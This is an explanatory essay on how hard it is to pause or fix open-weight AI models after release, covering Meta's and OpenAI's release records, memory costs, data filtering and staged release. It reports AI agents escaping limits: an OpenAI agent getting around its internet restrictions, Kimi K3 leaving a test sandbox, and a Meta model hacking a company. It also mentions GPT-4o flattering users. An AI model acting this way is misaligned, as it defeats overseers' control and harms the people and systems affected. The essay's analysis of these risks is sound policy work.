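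Faults that nobody planted can also escape notice if they are rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. A company hosting ten million conversations a day would have about 100 cases to find every day. An operator with 200 conversations a day would wait 500 days, on average, for a single case, and might dismiss it as a freak error. If 50,000 such operators ran the model, their users would together receive the same 100 pieces of dangerous advice a day, but it would be unusual for any one operator to see two in a year. The operators could discover the pattern only by pooling their reports, and most have no obvious place to send them.

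An operator may also be unaware that strangers are using its copy. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 384 Ollama servers for *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* and found that 309 answered at least one type of request from people who had not logged in. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use such machines to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity. The owner might notice only that the computer had become slow, but would have every reason to stop the misuse and could do so by changing one setting.

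### How size limits the number of operators

A model can have fifty thousand operators only if it fits on ordinary computers. To run at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in fast memory. The memory required is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The most common format for sharing weights uses two bytes per weight. Quantization can cut this to half a byte (four bits), usually with some loss of quality.

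| Model | Weights | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | 6 billion | 12 GB | 3 GB |
| Galactica, largest version | 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB |
| A model of one trillion weights | 1,000 billion | 2,000 GB (2 TB) | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

The calculation leaves out the extra memory a model needs while it runs, but it shows why GPT-4chan can run on a home computer with a good graphics card and Kimi K3 cannot. At the size given in Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, Kimi K3 needs 70 high-end processors with 80 GB of memory each at two bytes per weight, or 18 after compression. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of eight such processors at about $200,000, so 18 would cost about $450,000. Most people who use a model this large will therefore rent the hardware or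 pay a company that already runs the model.

A model is easier to stop when fewer operators run it, because fewer have to agree. If each operator independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to a request to stop, five operators would all agree about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but fifty would all agree only about 0.5% of the time. Real companies do not decide independently, and a public scandal or a government request could persuade all of them at once. But a company that stops offering a popular model loses customers to those that continue, so one holdout can undo much of what the others achieve.

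Companies that rent out computers also have power over the copies run on them, though it is less direct. Hou and colleagues found 320,102 internet-reachable services running AI models or closely related tools, and Amazon's cloud hosted 88,257 of them. Amazon could enforce a rule on all the customers running those services at once, if it knew what they were running. But more than 100,000 other services were spread among small cloud companies, universities, hobbyists and the like. These figures overstate the number of operators, since a single web domain accounted for 6,206 of the services.

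The machines are also spread across countries. About 30% of those in the Ollama study were in China and 20% in the United States. Hou and colleagues, who searched for 15 programs including Ollama, found about 35% in the United States and 18% in China. In both studies, most were outside the United States. MacCarthy accepts that offshore facilities are the real obstacle to enforcing his proposed ban, and hopes that cooperation with China will help.

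This kind of joint action already cannot stop small models, because an ordinary gaming computer can run them. In the Ollama study, the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion weights, found on 26% of machines, and 72% of the compression formats observed were four-bit. At four bits, a model of 14 billion weights takes about 7 GB.

Larger models will gradually become affordable to more people as hardware prices fall. If the price of memory and processors halved every two years, which is only an assumption, the hardware needed to run a compressed Kimi K3 would fall from $450,000 to about $28,000 in eight years, which a small business could afford. Someone who wants only a few answers and can accept slow output could run the model sooner, using slower, cheaper memory. Providers acting together therefore have the most power over a large model soon after its release.

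### OpenAI's pause and Kimi K3

On 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting it take actions such as searching the web or running code. The company also decided never to resume training the model involved.

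OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after it disclosed other incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October after tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

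OpenAI could impose the pause on everyone who worked with these models because it held the weights, but its control was imperfect. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. After a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, had not verified its fixes for the weaknesses they found.

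In August 2026 the American security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left the closed environment where the firm was testing it. The incident raises the question of who could have paused the model.

Frontier Security could pause its own copy. It ran the test independently, using free software from the UK AI Security Institute (Insurance Journal, 2026), so neither the institute nor Moonshot was in charge of the test. Moonshot could have suspended its paid service, stopped training the next version and taken down its download page. But it had already published the weights, which other developers could "download, modify and host" without Moonshot (Avcioglu, 2026, *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*).

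OpenAI's one decision covered training, evaluation and tool use, but for Kimi K3 different people control these activities. People who fine-tune the weights train their own derivatives, anyone with enough hardware can evaluate the model, and each company that runs it decides whether its customers may connect it to tools. All of them would have had to pause separately, and few had a strong reason to, because the misbehaviour had happened in somebody else's test and had harmed none of them. A company selling access to Kimi K3 might reasonably have tightened its own network rules and kept the model.

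Kimi K3's size made a joint pause more feasible than it would be for a model that runs on a laptop. If Moonshot and the largest hosting companies had suspended it together for a week of testing, most users would have lost access, and a customer who wanted it back would have had to rent or buy a room's worth of hardware. But the people most willing to do that would include anyone who wanted the model for the attacks NIST had tested.

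## Whether developers correct the next release instead

A developer that cannot recall the copies of its last model can still correct the next one before release. Microsoft did this when it left the voice-copying component out of a later VibeVoice model. If developers did this regularly, a weaker form of the self-correction argument would still hold. Faulty models would stay in use, but each new model would have fewer faults than the last. Meta and OpenAI both have enough of a public record to check whether they do this.

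### Meta after Galactica

Meta had let anyone download Galactica, but it released its next language models, the LLaMA family of February 2023, only to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations, who had to apply and accept a non-commercial licence. When someone asked Yann LeCun why researchers had to fill in a form, he replied that the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face", according to a VentureBeat article that AIPressRoom reposted. By his account, Meta was reacting to its critics, and he gave no sign of thinking they had been right. Requiring an application also doesn't stop a model from inventing facts, which was Galactica's fault.

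Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat a year after the episode that there had been "a lot of good lessons learned" and that she still received many requests for Galactica.

The restriction on LLaMA lasted about a week. A 4chan user then posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package, and others put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Meta filed takedown requests. One programmer got the 13-billion-weight version running on a laptop, and another built a chatbot on LLaMA that users prompted into hate speech. The second programmer said he had obtained his copy legitimately, so Meta's application form may not have stopped him even without the leak. The restriction did make some developers more careful. Stanford researchers held back the weights of Alpaca, a model they had derived from LLaMA, while they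 discussed the matter with Meta.

In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence, and it released later Llama models in much the same way. It may have concluded that an application form keeps out only honest people, and that the leak had done little visible damage. *Runaway LLaMA* similarly judged that open language models had so far done much more good than harm. Meta also had a business reason. Nolan (2026) writes in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that the Llama models gave Meta influence over the wider industry, even as its rivals earned more by selling access to theirs.

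### Meta's Muse models

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune (2025)). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not release its weights. Meta cited safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. Fortune (2026) described the model as mainly an in-house tool for Meta's products. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised on the day of the launch that the Muse family would also include open models.

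Meta kept that promise on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that it had trained to imitate its larger one and published under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026)). On 15 October it published the weights of a version of Muse Spark itself. It had already launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it is keeping closed. Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, gave security and performance as reasons (Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026)).

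Meta thought Muse Spark unsafe to publish in April but had released an open version by October. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta explains that it gave this version "additional safety post-training" because open weights carry risks of their own, and that the model met the release thresholds in its internal framework. Meta made this correction at the right time, but safety training is also the kind of safeguard that operators can most easily train away, and the announcement does not mention testing an altered version. It refers readers to detailed results on the model's information page and promises a full evaluation report "soon". If that report reveals problems, Meta will be unable to fix them in copies that people have already downloaded.

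There could be many such people. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and Meta says it runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory. At one byte per weight, it would take 816 GB, which fits in that memory. A joint pause by the large hosting companies might work for Kimi K3, but it would not stop copies of Muse Spark Open running on people's own computers.

Zuckerberg gives his reasons in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on the day of the Muse Glimmer release. He argues that the greatest danger is a few companies or governments controlling the best AI, that many competing systems will keep one another in check, and that America must lead in open models. He also warns that slowing American releases by even a month could significantly increase the risk of losing that lead. Avoiding such a delay leaves little time for tests.

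He is more cautious about biological weapons. He thinks there is little history to judge the risk by, and writes that the strategy should change "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". That plan is workable for a hosted model, but the change would come too late for a published model that had already caused harm. Some of his other proposals avoid this problem, such as controls on the physical production of harmful materials, which would apply whatever model a person had used.

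He also announced that Meta's board would approve the criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. That could become a real check on releases, though Zuckerberg controls the company.

Others see commercial motives in the strategy. Nolan suggests that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Platformer points out that the policies in the essay, including export controls that hold back Meta's Chinese rivals and legal protection for training on other companies' models, would help Meta's business. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. The incident evidently did not delay Muse Glimmer, though that model is much smaller and might not have posed the same risk.

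On balance, the record looks more like a series of commercial choices with safety conditions attached than like learning from harm. Meta's policy has changed direction four times since Galactica, and only the first change clearly followed from something that had gone wrong. In 2026 Meta kept its best model closed and published weaker ones, which could reflect either caution or a wish to profit from the best model and win goodwill with the next best. A model that Meta had good business reasons to publish but withheld because of a test result would help distinguish the two motives. Muse Spark in April comes closest, but Meta was also building its own products on that model. Meta has not settled on a rule either, and in September it would not say whether it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

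### OpenAI's tests on an altered model

OpenAI twice delayed its open-weight model in the summer of 2025, the second time for safety tests, and released gpt-oss on 5 August. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one of those tests. Developers normally measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, objected that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. They therefore trained a nearly finished copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and cyberattacks.

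OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. The altered model almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities, so OpenAI had to decide whether the model would be safe to publish without its refusals.

The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that its hosted model o3 was below that level, so o3 served as a reference point.

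In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1, another open-weight model. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

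OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)). Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing added little risk, but cautioned that their measurements were noisy and that the model might have unintended effects in areas they had not measured.

This is the best example of correction before release in either company's record, because the result could have gone the other way while OpenAI still held the only copies. OpenAI had recently treated a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and did not publish its weights. It gave up little by withholding them, since it earns its money from hosted models and would probably have kept them private anyway.

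Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level. Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable for a single release but can mislead over several. Suppose a model becomes dangerous 30 points above the best one now available, and every developer publishes only if its model is no more than three points ahead of the best one available at the time. Ten releases could reach the dangerous level even though every developer followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

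They hoped other developers would use their approach. Seven months later, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### What a developer can build in

Tests measure a model's abilities without changing them. To make a model safer after publication, a developer has to build in protection that operators cannot easily switch off. The most promising method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because an attacker then has to train the model on the subject instead of recovering knowledge already in the model.

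The evidence on filtering is mixed, however. The UK AI Security Institute reports strong results from its joint work with EleutherAI and Oxford, and similar results from Anthropic. But OpenAI cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half and found no substantial effect. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction.

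A likely explanation is that the same fact appears in many documents. If ten documents contain it and a filter has a 50% chance of removing each one, the chance that it removes all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the filter has a 99% chance of removing each one, the chance of removing all ten is about 90% (0.99¹⁰). This calculation is simplified, since a model may need to see a fact several times to learn it, but it suggests that removing half the documents is a poor test of filtering. Casper and colleagues likewise suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal.

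The joint study's thorough filtering method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it discarded many harmless documents. A developer may also finish a long training run before discovering that its filter failed, and then have to start again.

Filtering training data works much better for removing knowledge of a subject than for changing how a model responds. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing whole fields of science can give lasting protection, while removing examples of toxic language does not. Filtering out a topic could not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering people, because flattery is a way of answering. Hacking is also hard to filter, because people who defend computer systems need much of the same knowledge as those who attack them. Filtering may work better for image models. Stability AI's filtered successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost much of the targeted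 ability, though many users rejected it for that reason.

Developers have also tried training models to resist later alteration. Casper and colleagues report that the versions that resist longest tend to lose general knowledge and fluency, which makes them worse products.

Outside audits can show how well such protections hold. In a full-access audit, the auditors receive the weights and may alter them, as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss. Developers learn more from this than from audits that only send the model questions, but the results cover only the alterations the auditors tried. Researchers have mostly studied further training, although merging or compressing models can also weaken safety, and there is no standard set of tests. Casper and colleagues fear that developers could add superficial safeguards that do well in weak tests.

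| Measure before release | What it can do | After somebody alters the published model |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Stops casual misuse | Further training removes it cheaply |
| Filtering the training data | Keeps the model ignorant of a dangerous subject | Lasts longest, but users can supply the missing documents |
| Full-access audit | Shows what an attacker could make of the model | Its findings hold for the alterations the auditors tried |
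| Period on the developer's servers | Shows how people really use the model, with rollback available | Covers the hosted version only |

### Running the model as a service first

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and watches what happens before it publishes the weights. The developer can still withdraw the model while it runs only on the developer's own servers, as OpenAI did with an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Once the developer shares the weights with approved users, any of them can leak the weights to the public, as happened with LLaMA.

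Meta's latest release was in effect staged, whether or not Meta planned it that way. Muse Spark 1.2, the version Meta said it would open, was on the market by 10 August, so Meta had at least two months to observe how people used it before publishing the weights on 15 October. The open version had extra training, so it differed slightly from the one on the market.

A developer can also let customers train the model further on the developer's own servers, so that it sees early which derivatives people are likely to make. Casper and colleagues discuss a more ambitious arrangement in which users run most of the model themselves and the developer keeps a part that every answer has to pass through. The developer could then still stop the model, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and sending data between the user's computer and the developer's slows every answer. Another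 idea is to publish the weights in encrypted form and let only the developer prepare inputs for them. Current methods handle models with tens of millions of weights, whereas Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. Casper and colleagues treat all of these as steps toward an open release, not as substitutes for one.

If Microsoft had offered VibeVoice only as a hosted service for the ten days it took to discover the misuse, it could have shut the service down with no copies outside the company.

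### Faults that nobody was looking for

Testing works best on faults that the testers have thought of. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biological and cyber threats because those were already on its list of risks, and it could write questions aimed at them. A fault outside the list turns up only if a test happens to trigger it.

If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a test with 9,900 prompts, the number OctoAI's partner used on WizardLM-2, has about a 9% chance (1 − 0.99999⁹⁹⁰⁰) of finding at least one case, assuming the prompts resemble ordinary use. A large hosted service would encounter such cases every day, and the developer could withdraw the model as soon as somebody recognised the pattern. Hosting a model before publishing its weights therefore gives the developer much of the ability to find and correct failures that publication removes, but only until the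 weights are published.

Some faults would appear only after the weights are released, because people who have the weights can change the model in ways that customers of a service cannot. A model can also grow more dangerous without any change to its weights, as people build better tools around it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple tools and that better ones might have raised their scores. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of further training and longer reasoning took a model well beyond its advertised abilities. A 2025 test measured what gpt-oss could do with the tools available then, and OpenAI can't withdraw the model if later tools make it more dangerous.

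The UK AI Security Institute therefore also lists the option of not publishing a high-risk model at all. Only this option fully preserves rollback, but it prevents outsiders from studying the weights or repairing flaws in them.

### When other developers publish anyway

A developer can hold back only its own models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about 6 to 12 months, so even if every leading company kept a dangerous ability private, someone else would probably publish a model with it within a year or so. Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed does not bind Moonshot, which had already published Kimi K3.

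The delay is still worth having. Zuckerberg calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" to a competing company, and two months could be just as valuable to people fixing their software before attackers get a capable model. His essay proposes giving governments early access to new models for that purpose. But holding back a release gives them less time when rivals are close behind, and a company that expects to be overtaken may see no benefit in waiting.

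OpenAI's method makes this pressure explicit because it takes into account what people can already download. A developer that tests a new model against the best open-weight one will find less added risk if someone else has recently released a dangerous model. Anyone making this comparison now has to include Kimi K3, regardless of what Moonshot tested before releasing it.
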